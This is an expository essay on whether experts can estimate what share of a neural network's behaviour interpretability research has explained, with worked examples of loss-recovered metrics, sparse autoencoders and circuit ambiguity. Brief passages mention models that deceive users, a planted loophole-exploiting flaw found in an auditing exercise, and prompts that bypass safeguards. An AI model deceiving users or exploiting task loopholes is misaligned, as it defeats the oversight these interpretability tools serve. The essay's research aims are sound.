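# Expert Elicitation of How Much of a Neural Network's Behaviour Has Been Explained

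## The question, and why experts are asked it

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' estimates of an unknown quantity as probability distributions that express their uncertainty. Volcanologists, nuclear engineers and food regulators use it when they need a number they cannot measure. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field that studies how trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, turn inputs into outputs. People often ask its researchers how much of a network they now understand. The researchers mostly answer with phrases and occasionally with percentages, and it is rarely clear what the percentages refer to. It is an open question whether a structured procedure could turn such answers into a trustworthy figure.

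### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. The smallest working unit, a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are weights, b is another adjustable number, and a is the neuron's activation. (Many networks use a smoother curve than this sharp cut-off at zero, but the idea is the same.) The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Dario Amodei, April 2025) describes an early example from image networks, in which a neuron that responds to cars takes input from neurons that respond to wheels, and responds when the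 wheels are in the lower part of the car.

Training produced that rule; nobody wrote it into the network. The network makes a prediction, a formula measures how bad the prediction was, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described this adjustment to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, as the instruction "Be a bit more like this data point next time". The measure of badness is called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the word that actually follows. If p was one half, the loss is about 0.69; if p was one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. The average loss over a large body of text is the usual summary of how well the model predicts.

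Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network exactly and rerun the network as often as they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But they lack an explanation, meaning a human-readable account, specific enough to test, of what a part of the network computes.

Explaining a neural network one neuron at a time has worked poorly. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but Amodei reports that in language models the great majority responded to unrelated words and concepts. This is called superposition. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons. Researchers now look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that corresponds to some property of the input or output, usually spread over many neurons.

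The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network which researchers train to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder computes a much longer list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

where each d is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature and c is a constant. In the common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and the researcher picks λ, which sets the exchange rate between the two. Somebody then has to work out what each feature stands for, typically by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. Amodei says that Anthropic, the company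 he runs, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized models, and that it uses an AI system to label them because the number is far beyond what people could read through. One of them corresponded to hedging or hesitating, another to genres of music that express discontent.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei's example is a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature, which activates a Texas feature through a circuit for location, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates Austin. The model could have stored the answer to this question directly, but the finding is that it takes an intermediate step. The account can be tested, because if it is right, suppressing the Texas feature should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing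 it with another state's feature should favour that state's capital.

The bluntest test of this sort is ablation, in which a researcher removes a part's contribution, for instance by replacing its output with its average over many inputs, and measures what changes. If ablating a group of neurons raises the model's loss from 2.0 to 2.3, those neurons were helping the model predict. If the loss stays the same, either they weren't helping on these inputs or another part compensated for their removal.

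The Dallas circuit explains how one model answers one kind of question. Amodei wrote that his company had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions. Gaps like this lead people to ask what percentage of a model's behaviour has been explained.

### Why people want a single figure

The most obvious use of an estimate is to judge progress. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model capability. In 2025 he thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In the longer run, Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI that would have a high probability of catching tendencies to lie or seek power,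 as well as weaknesses that let users' prompts bypass a model's safeguards. He said he would bet strongly on reaching something like that within five to ten years.

The share of a network's features that researchers can explain is a better measure of whether they are keeping up than a count of papers or explained features, because the networks grow too. If researchers double the number of features they can account for while the models come to contain four times as many, the share explained halves, even though everyone in the field may feel they have made progress.

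A figure could also help people decide what to research, provided it is broken down into separate estimates. Suppose a panel thought that researchers could explain a fair portion of how models recall facts and almost nothing of how they plan over many steps. A funder would learn more from those two estimates than from their average. Amodei asked companies, academics and independent researchers to put more effort into the field, and some of them will want to know which parts of the network need more work.

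Then there is safety, where the stakes are highest and, I would argue on the evidence, the link to a percentage is weakest.

A developer might want to claim that it has inspected a model's internals and found nothing dangerous. Such inspections already appear in release documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on capabilities and safety tests published with the model in February 2026, describes experiments that used interpretability methods to help assess whether the model behaves as intended.

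A low share explained weakens any such claim, because researchers cannot vouch for the parts of the network they don't understand. A high share is not enough to establish the claim, since researchers might explain 95% of a network that deceives its users on rare occasions, and the mechanism for the deception could be entirely in the other 5%.

Finding a problem also does not always require explaining a high share of a model's behaviour. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded without first explaining most of the model, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools.

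Anthropic's interpretability team says it wants to explain the behaviour of large language models and to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. Its early work mapped internal mechanisms, and it now increasingly applies its methods to real models. Such a team may also care less about the total share of behaviour explained than about whether its tools can find the next problem. The total still matters to outsiders who have to decide how far to rely on an inspection.

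Outsiders have had little basis for judging how well AI is understood. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* recounts how the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told governments that the "black box" problem of AI had been solved. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, later said that he had not proofread it and that it was "clearly incorrect". The article is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that campaigns against building superhuman AI, so the source is not neutral, but Carmack's retraction does not depend on that. A careful estimate from a panel, even a very uncertain one, would have given officials something to compare with the firm's claim.

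### Why measurement does not settle the matter

Researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network, and some of their metrics are good. But each metric covers only one aspect of understanding, so researchers ask experts to judge how much of the network's behaviour has been explained overall.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the field with neuroscience and distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. An ablation, for example, can show that a part matters to a behaviour, but several accounts of what the part does may fit the same result. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. When researchers ablate attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, later components can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. Similarly, briefly silencing one song region of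 a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, yet permanent damage to it causes only a temporary deficit. An observer who saw only one of these experiments would misjudge what the region contributes.

A researcher may be able to recover a property of a sentence, such as its grammatical structure, from a network's activations even though the network never uses that property for its task. A list of every property that can be recovered this way would then overstate how much of the network's computation researchers have explained.

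A percentage is harder to define for features, because the list of things to explain is not fixed. Hu and colleagues point out that the features from a sparse autoencoder are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity. Retraining the autoencoder may change individual features, even where the broader region of activation space they occupy stays much the same. Labelling 80% of one dictionary of features therefore doesn't mean that 80% of another has been labelled, and neither dictionary is obviously the correct one for the network.

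The same looseness affects circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests two strategies for explaining a network. One finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it. The other starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network's activity for a place where the algorithm might be running. Neither gave a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity. Someone with a well-tested account of one such circuit clearly knows something about the network, but when a rival account passes the same tests, the tests don't measure how much of the behaviour that person has explained.

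The question is hard partly because the field has not agreed on what counts as an explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Newer methods make the term harder to apply. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. A person has to decide case by case whether such a text describes what the network computes, and whether it is specific enough to test.

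An organiser could pick one metric and report its value instead of convening a panel. This is a reasonable choice, but someone must first decide that the metric is a good measure of understanding, and readers who disagree will give the result less weight.

### What elicitation would add

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began to erupt in 1995, and officials had to decide which areas to evacuate and when people could go home. Instruments recorded earthquakes, gas and the swelling of the ground, but nobody could read from them the probability that the growing lava dome would collapse and send hot ash towards a particular village. The scientists on the island disagreed about that probability. Willy Aspinall, a specialist in hazard assessment, introduced a structured procedure. The scientists gave estimates with ranges of uncertainty, and a rule fixed in advance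 combined them, giving more weight to those who had done better on test questions. Officials received probabilities that still showed the disagreement, rather than the view of whoever spoke most forcefully.

The interpretability case resembles this in that the evidence is plentiful but partial, and the people who work with it daily know things that aren't in the published record, such as which parts of a model they tried to explain and gave up on. It differs in that volcano forecasters can eventually check their forecasts against what the volcano does, whereas no later event shows what share of a network researchers had explained in a given year.

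Searches of the web and a preprint archive, using several wordings, found no published study that asked a panel of experts this question under a structured protocol.

An expert in such a study would normally answer in quantiles, which are values that the expert thinks the true answer falls below with stated probabilities, commonly 5%, 50% and 95%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert estimating some exactly defined share of a model gives 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true share is below 0.02, an even chance that it is below 0.08, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.30, which leaves a 90% chance that it is between 0.02 and 0.30. A colleague might give 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09. If both were asked only for a single best guess, they would appear to agree, but their quantiles show that he is much more certain than she is. An organiser could check whose confidence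 is justified by asking them both questions with known answers.

A wide range doesn't reveal why it is wide. An expert who answers 0.02 to 0.30 may be unsure about the network, or unsure what the organisers meant by "explained". Only the first kind of doubt is about the quantity the organisers wanted to estimate, and they can keep the second out only by defining the share of behaviour explained exactly before they ask anyone.

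## What "the share explained" can mean

A share is one amount divided by another, so anyone who asks what share of a network's behaviour researchers have explained has to choose both amounts. Depending on the denominator, the same explanation of the same network can score 90%, 33% or less than zero. Experts could reasonably be asked to estimate at least five different quantities, and each can be high while something important is still unexplained.

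| Target quantity | Numerator | Denominator | What a high value can leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components labelled | Neurons, heads or features with a tested label | All neurons, heads or features on the chosen list | How the components work together, and whatever the unlabelled ones do |
| Activation variance reconstructed | Variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces | All variation in the activations | Small variations that have large effects on the output |
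| Loss recovered | Baseline loss minus loss with the explanation in place | Baseline loss minus the full network's loss | Rare or difficult predictions that barely change the average |
| Behaviours accounted for | Prompts or behaviours whose outcome the explanation predicts | All prompts or behaviours on an agreed list | Anything off the list, and the steps by which the network reaches its answers |
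| Gain over a weaker model | Weaker model's loss minus loss with the explanation in place | Weaker model's loss minus the full network's loss | Whatever the weaker model could already do, if researchers build on that model without explaining it |

### Labels, reconstructions and predictions

The share explained is easiest to compute as the fraction of features that researchers have labelled. If a sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of 10,000 features and researchers have tested labels for 9,000 of them, the share is 90%. This fraction gives every feature the same weight, although one of the 1,000 unlabelled features may affect the output more than hundreds of the others. It also treats each label as either right or wrong, when many are roughly right.

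That last problem came up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written debate mainly between Neel Nanda and two sceptics from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. One example was a neuron that responds to French text. Greenblatt suspected that a model has many such neurons. They can't all do the same job, so each probably does something narrower than its label suggests. A researcher who predicted such a neuron's activation from the label alone would get the broad pattern right but might miss most of what makes the neuron useful to the model. Nanda agreed that there are several French neurons and that some matter far more than others.

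The share of activation variance reconstructed avoids labels altogether. It measures how closely an autoencoder rebuilds the network's activity:

variance reconstructed = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x and x̂ are again the activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, x̄ is the average of x over all inputs, and the sums run over the inputs. A value of 95% means that the reconstruction misses 5% of the variation. The formula doesn't measure how the network uses that 5%. A network could use a very small variation to decide whether to refuse a request, and an autoencoder could leave it out with almost no effect on its score. Conversely, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations*, some features help to reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the model's behaviour.

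Even a perfect reconstruction of a network's activations can rely on concepts the network doesn't use. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on the 2023 dialogue, imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers interpret the request and reduce it to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty draw the animal from those numbers. He guessed that an autoencoder trained on the later layers would produce features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because those are the clusters in the data. But the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe, and they would draw a unicorn just as readily given the right fifty numbers. Researchers could therefore label every feature and reconstruct nearly all the variance without knowing how the network draws.

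A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that this network is unusually favourable to the objection because it does only one thing. A language model can do an enormous number of things but does roughly one at a time, so a dictionary of limited size may have to describe each task in terms closer to the network's own. Sam Marks added that he and his collaborators had trained autoencoders on a small language model, and again on the same model with random weights. Most of the features from the random network showed no obvious pattern. If good features came only from the structure of the text, they should have appeared in both. Greenblatt noted that a similar experiment at Anthropic gave a less clear result when the researchers scored the features automatically. I think the evidence weakens Bushnaq's objection but doesn't show that any given dictionary is written in the network's own terms.

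Counting behaviours is closer to what most people mean by the question. An organiser draws up 1,000 prompts, and researchers use their explanation to predict what the model will do with each. If they are right about 950, the share explained is 95%. The weakness of this method is that a different 1,000 prompts would give a different share for the same explanation. A list of ordinary requests, for example, will contain few or no cases in which the model deceives anyone.

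An explanation can also predict a network's outputs correctly and be wrong about how the network works. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. For example, a machine that adds by carrying digits can give the same answers as a table of sums on every addition anyone tries. A description of the machine as a table would then have perfect behavioural faithfulness but be wrong about how the machine adds.

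### Loss recovered and its baseline

Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts when an explanation takes over from the part it describes. A researcher writes the explanation as a program, or takes an autoencoder's reconstruction, and feeds its output to the rest of the network in place of the real part's output. The share is then

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with explanation) / (baseline loss − full loss)

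The full loss is the loss of the intact network. The baseline loss is the loss without the explanation, and it depends on what the researcher puts in the explanation's place.

Take an invented language model with a full loss of 3.0. With the explanation in place the loss rises to 3.4, which means that the correct next word gets, on a geometric average, about two thirds of the probability that the intact model gave it. Suppose that ablating the same parts, with nothing to replace them except their average output, gives a loss of 7.0. Then the explanation recovers

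(7.0 − 3.4) / (7.0 − 3.0) = 3.6 / 4.0 = 90%

A simple model that knows only how often words follow one another might have a loss of 3.6. With that as the baseline, the share is

(3.6 − 3.4) / (3.6 − 3.0) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 33%

And if the developer's previous model had a loss of 3.3, the share of the new model's improvement that the explanation recovers is

(3.3 − 3.4) / (3.3 − 3.0) = −0.1 / 0.3 = −33%

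The explanation and its shortfall of 0.4 are the same in all three cases, but the shortfall is divided by a different gap each time: 0.4 is 10% of 4.0, 67% of 0.6 and 133% of 0.3. A reader can convert one share into another with the four losses, but not with "90%" alone.

A negative value means that the previous model predicts text better than the explanation does. Measured against the ablation baseline, the previous model would score 92.5%, so an explanation of the new model must score higher than that before its average loss is any evidence that it covers something new. But a negative value doesn't prove that the explanation has missed everything new. The loss is an average, so an explanation could capture a new ability perfectly and still lose more than it gains by handling commas badly.

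The ablation baseline makes almost any explanation look good, because a network with parts disabled can be extremely bad at its task. If the ablated network makes confident mistakes, it may do worse than a constant guess, and then an explanation that also does worse than a constant guess can still recover a large share of the loss. A weaker model is a more demanding baseline, but if that model is the developer's previous one, the baseline changes with each release, so the share explained can change even when researchers' understanding has not.

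### One claim, two percentages

A short exchange about induction heads best illustrates how much the definition matters. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains the name "Mary Okafor" and "Mary" appears again later, the head finds the word that followed the earlier "Mary" and raises the probability of that word, "Okafor". In strict induction, the head does only this.

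Shlegeris said that the claim that these heads "do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation on his favourite metric, which he described as the proportion of what is going on that one has explained. Nanda thought 1% was far too low and asked for a concrete definition. He asked whether Shlegeris meant that replacing the heads with a program that does strict induction would recover 1% of the loss compared with mean ablation. Shlegeris replied that the program would do much better, perhaps 10–20%. Greenblatt thought 10–20% was about right, though he also expected far more than 1% for small models made only of attention heads.

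One expert in that dialogue gave two figures for the same claim, at least ten times apart, without changing his mind about anything. He never gave a formula for his favourite metric. If one panel member used that metric and another used loss recovered, their answers could differ by a factor of ten or more even if they agreed about every fact.

Greenblatt based his agreement on Redwood Research's experiments with causal scrubbing. *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the idea that an explanation implies which internal activations are interchangeable. If an attention head only detects whether the current word has appeared before, its activation on one text should be replaceable by its activation on any other text where the answer is the same. The researcher makes all the swaps that the explanation permits and measures the loss. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that, in a two-layer,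 attention-only language model, a simple induction hypothesis explained 35% of the loss and a slightly more general one explained 89%. According to the post, even its final hypotheses were not fully specific or fully understandable to humans.

A similar gap appears with an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. When earlier parts of the model are about to predict a word that is already in the text, the head lowers that word's probability, which its discoverers call copy suppression. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy, Cody Rushing and others, examined this head. According to Nanda, who supervised the work, the researchers recovered 77% of the loss across ordinary text when they restricted the head to behaviour resembling copy suppression. The share fell to 30–40% when they also replaced the signal that controls the head's attention with only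 the part they thought mattered.

Here the stricter explanation scores lower because its claim is more precise, rather than because of the baseline. A more precise claim can be wrong in more ways. The looser explanation says only that the head suppresses copying of some sort, which allows a good deal of variation, while the stricter one specifies exactly which part of its input the head uses. Taking the lower end of Nanda's range, the stricter explanation scores less than half as much as the looser one, though it tells a researcher more. Nanda described a reassuring check in which his students looked at a random sample from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, after filtering out the obvious copy suppression. As far as he knew, they found mostly variants of the same behaviour, but he said he was not confident of the details.

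### How high a share is high enough

Shlegeris did not regard 30–40% as a complete explanation, and asked how anyone had settled on figures like 50% as a sign of progress. His more basic objection was to the scale, because GPT-2 Small already closes most of the gap in performance between a mean-ablated model and GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. A researcher could therefore recover most of GPT-4's loss without explaining anything GPT-4 can do that GPT-2 Small cannot.

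To turn this into a threshold, Greenblatt proposed using the curve that relates models' loss to the computing power used in training to find how strong a model would have the same loss as the explanation. By his rough arithmetic, which he said he should double-check, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than about 98% of the loss, with simple word statistics as the baseline, would predict text no better than its predecessor GPT-3.5. If his numbers are roughly right, an explanation that recovered 90% could cover only abilities that a much weaker and less worrying model also had, and researchers would need to recover about 99% before they could say they had explained what made GPT-4 different.

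Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 a compelling point, but he did not accept that the field needs anything like 99%. He expected the differences that matter for safety to come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. He thought this might be true of most of the difference between the models, although the study he had in mind used models much smaller than GPT-3.5. Explaining those few places would be valuable even if the rest of the text stayed mysterious. He also suspected that some of the missing loss comes from clumsy experiments. Ablation puts a network into states that never occurred in training, and it may perform badly there even when the explanation is sound. Shlegeris was unpersuaded and asked why the lost performance shouldn't simply mean that the explanation was wrong. Greenblatt suggested partly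 fixing the problem by retraining the rest of the network around the explanation before measuring the loss.

I think Nanda's reply is right about the threshold and damaging to the metric. If the important differences lie in a few places, an explanation can recover 90% of the loss and include them, or recover 99% and omit them. Greenblatt conceded the first half of this: an explanation below his threshold might well capture things specific to GPT-4, but nobody could tell from the average loss. The sensible response is to measure the share on tasks where the stronger and weaker models differ widely. Greenblatt's example was a set of programming problems of the sort used in job interviews, where he put GPT-4 at 50% correct and GPT-3.5 at 20%. An explanation that reached 40% would recover two thirds of the gain:

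(40 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 67%

Shlegeris suggested a variant in which researchers derive an explanation from a large model and add it to a small one, aiming to bring the small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance on such a task. Success would be direct evidence that the explanation contains knowledge the small model lacked, but it would not show how the small model does the rest. Both sceptics expected the attempt to fail because it was much harder than anything interpretability researchers had done.

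The standard also depends on what the explanation is for. Nanda agreed that some purposes need an extremely high share. He thought the plan to rule out a deceptive feature by listing every feature in a model would require something like 99.9%. Shlegeris doubted that even this plan has a single threshold. Each further part explained would make it somewhat more likely that the model is safe, and the useful quantity is the size of that increase.

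Nanda's view of the field has since changed. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he was running Google DeepMind's interpretability team and had moved from hoping to reverse-engineer models fully to treating interpretability as one useful tool among many. The interview's summary describes a move from a low chance of an enormous benefit to a high chance of a moderate one. On that view, a lab can get value from tools that explain only a modest share of a model's behaviour, which makes the dispute over 99% less central. The lab still needs to know which share it means, because the figure depends on the baseline, as it did in 2023.

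### Why shares do not add up

If specialists each study a different part of a network and estimate the share of behaviour it accounts for, their answers can be added when the share is a count. If one group labels 20% of the features on a fixed list and another group labels a different 30%, together they have labelled half. Shares of loss can't be added this way, because the effect of one part depends on what the other parts are doing.

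Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, and removing two heads, A and B, raises it to 4.0. One way to measure each head's share of that increase is to remove it alone. If the heads are redundant, either one can fully replace the other, so removing just one leaves the loss at 3.0. Each head then scores 0%, although together they account for the whole increase. If each head is useless without the other, removing either one raises the loss to 4.0, so each scores 100% and the shares add up to 200%.

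A version of the redundant case occurs in real networks. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small has a companion in the next layer that does a similar job. Once the earlier head has lowered a word's probability, the model is no longer about to predict that word, so the later head has nothing to suppress. When researchers ablate the earlier head, the prediction is still there for the later head to suppress, and *Copy Suppression* reports that the later head often takes over.

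*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports this kind of compensation across the full range of training text, even when researchers ablate a single head. Possibly 30% of the repair comes from ablation disturbing LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size. Removing a head changes the size of the total, so LayerNorm rescales everything that is left by a different amount. This gives some support to Nanda's suspicion about clumsy experiments, since part of what researchers measure after an ablation is a side effect of the removal.

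The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's earnings among its members, and it averages each member's contribution over every order in which they could join or leave. With the redundant heads, removing the first head has no effect and removing the second causes the full loss of 1.0. Each head goes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets an average of 50%. With the jointly necessary heads, removing the first causes the full loss and removing the second has no further effect, so each again gets 50%. The shares now total 100%, but they don't show whether the heads are redundant or jointly necessary, which is the most informative fact for a researcher who wants to know how the heads work.

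Nobody can work out the share explained for a whole network from separate scores for its parts. Researchers may test an explanation of one head while the rest of the network runs as normal, and recover 95% of that head's contribution. If they then replaced every head with its explanation at once, later heads would receive slightly wrong inputs, and the errors could grow from layer to layer or occasionally cancel. Greenblatt set a test of this kind for GPT-2 Medium. He said he would be very impressed by a method that could explain arbitrary parts of the model well enough that, with the method applied to every part, the model still performed as well as GPT-2 Small, the next size down.

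### When many explanations fit

All these quantities assume that researchers can tell whether they have found the right explanation of a part. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* show that this can be far from true. The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes.

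The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to test every circuit in it. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logical operations each neuron in a circuit could be performing, given its activations. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations, which makes more than 45,000 complete explanations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network also failed to produce a single explanation. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly, with each algorithm fitting in at least one place.

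The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. Training a network to do several operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

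The researchers acknowledge that a language model is very different from a network with six hidden neurons. A large model trained on many tasks may have far fewer rival explanations for each thing it does. But they argue, fairly, that anyone who believes this should show why the problem goes away.

All 85 XOR circuits reproduce the behaviour without error, so each would score 100% for behaviours accounted for. Requiring the internal steps to match still leaves hundreds of interpretations per circuit that fit the neurons' activations. An expert asked what share of "the true mechanism" researchers have found may reasonably answer that she does not know which mechanism is the true one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network does have one ideal explanation, given by its own learned internal structure, and that faithfulness means matching it. The XOR experiments are compatible with this view,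 but they show that the usual tests cannot identify the ideal explanation, so no one can measure how close a proposed explanation comes to it.

One way out is to stop requiring a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict and control the model, several may do equally well. An organiser who accepts this can ask experts what share of behaviour is covered by at least one explanation that passes an agreed test. This is a more modest quantity than the share understood, but it has the advantage that experts can be right or wrong about it.

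### Choosing between explanations

Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the same evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the philosophers' answers to interpretability. They note that two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. Their paper lists "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and defines most of them mathematically. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is correct. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that were not available when the researchers thought of the explanation. An explanation that fits every prompt the researchers examined but fails on prompts collected later is accurate but not fruitful.

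A further virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it with the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity

and call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would increase this. Suppose someone claims that a head copies names, finds that it ignores names after a colon, and adds an exception for colons. The exception makes the explanation more accurate and also longer. If researchers have to keep adding exceptions that cost more in length than they gain in accuracy, they are probably patching a wrong idea. Sparse autoencoders are open to this criticism, because a researcher who wants a better reconstruction can enlarge the dictionary or allow more features to be active at once, often without any other reason to do so.

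Circuits have a different weakness on this account. Researchers usually study each one alone and give no credit to an explanation that covers several behaviours with the same components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much better than naming every species of beetle in a forest without learning how any of them evolved. None of the five shares measures how well an explanation connects separate findings. For example, a panel estimating how many behaviours researchers could account for would give the same answer whether a hundred behaviours had a hundred unrelated explanations or one principle covered them all.

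Simplicity affects the share most directly, because without a simplicity requirement anyone could score 100% by offering the network as an explanation of itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical or mathematical operations that carry out the algorithm. A network's weights already give researchers the operations. The share explained is an interesting question only at the level of algorithms and goals, where an explanation has to be much shorter than the network and simple enough for a person to follow.

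One method, compact proofs, takes an explanation's length into account. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on the model's accuracy. They could prove the tightest limit by running the network on every possible input, but that takes an enormous amount of computing and no understanding. A good explanation allows a shorter proof because it shows which cases the program can treat alike. Researchers report both how tight the limit is and how much computing the proof took, so readers can see when a high score comes from an unreadable explanation that needs a lot of computing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this the most promising of the methods they examined, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative limits for much larger models.

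For those models the trade-off between length and accuracy is still a matter of judgement. Rohin Shah, in a comment on the 2023 dialogue, said that existing methods for finding circuits have to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99% of the loss. He guessed that networks really are that messy at the 99% level and that better methods would not change this. John Wentworth, another commenter, expected the opposite and blamed primitive methods. Either way, an expert estimating the share of loss recovered needs to know how long the explanation may be. For the same behaviour, she might say 99% if the explanation can include half the network and 30% if it has to fit on a page.

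## What can be measured without expert judgement

Once a researcher has chosen a network, an explanation and a set of inputs, a computer can calculate the share of the network's behaviour explained in several ways without further judgement. In most of these tests, the researcher replaces part of the network with something simpler, runs the result and compares it with the original. The tests differ in what they replace, and each can give an explanation an undeservedly high score.

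### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually score a sparse autoencoder by the variance it explains and by the loss recovered when its reconstruction replaces the real activations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) measures recovered loss against a network with all the activations at that point set to zero, a baseline that is easy to beat.

The share of variance an autoencoder explains can be close to meaningless when one direction dominates the activations. In some language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduced that direction exactly but missed a third of the remaining variance would still explain about 99.97% of the total. Delisle and Tan report a very similar result for an autoencoder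 that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The dominant direction also distorts the ranking of features. A few features can be combined in more than one way to build it, so each training run uses different ones, which then rank as the most important. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. A team that labelled its top 50 would mostly be labelling features that another run would not reproduce. To correct this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the new reconstructions did up to 44% less damage to the model's performance. The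 problem therefore looks fixable, but uncorrected percentages from affected models are unreliable.

An autoencoder may also reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data generated from known features. Three of the four explained around 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Autoencoders may do better on real activations, though a second experiment, which used them, was not much more encouraging. The researchers fixed either the feature directions or the pattern of activity at random values, trained the rest, and compared these partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers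 edited the model's behaviour through the features.

That result seems to conflict with the experiment by Sam Marks and his collaborators, in which autoencoders trained on a network with random weights found mostly patternless features. But the results can both be true, because the experiments randomised different things. Marks and his collaborators randomised the network, and their result suggests that good features reflect something the network learned. Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder, and their result suggests that the usual scores can barely distinguish a well-trained dictionary from a poor one.

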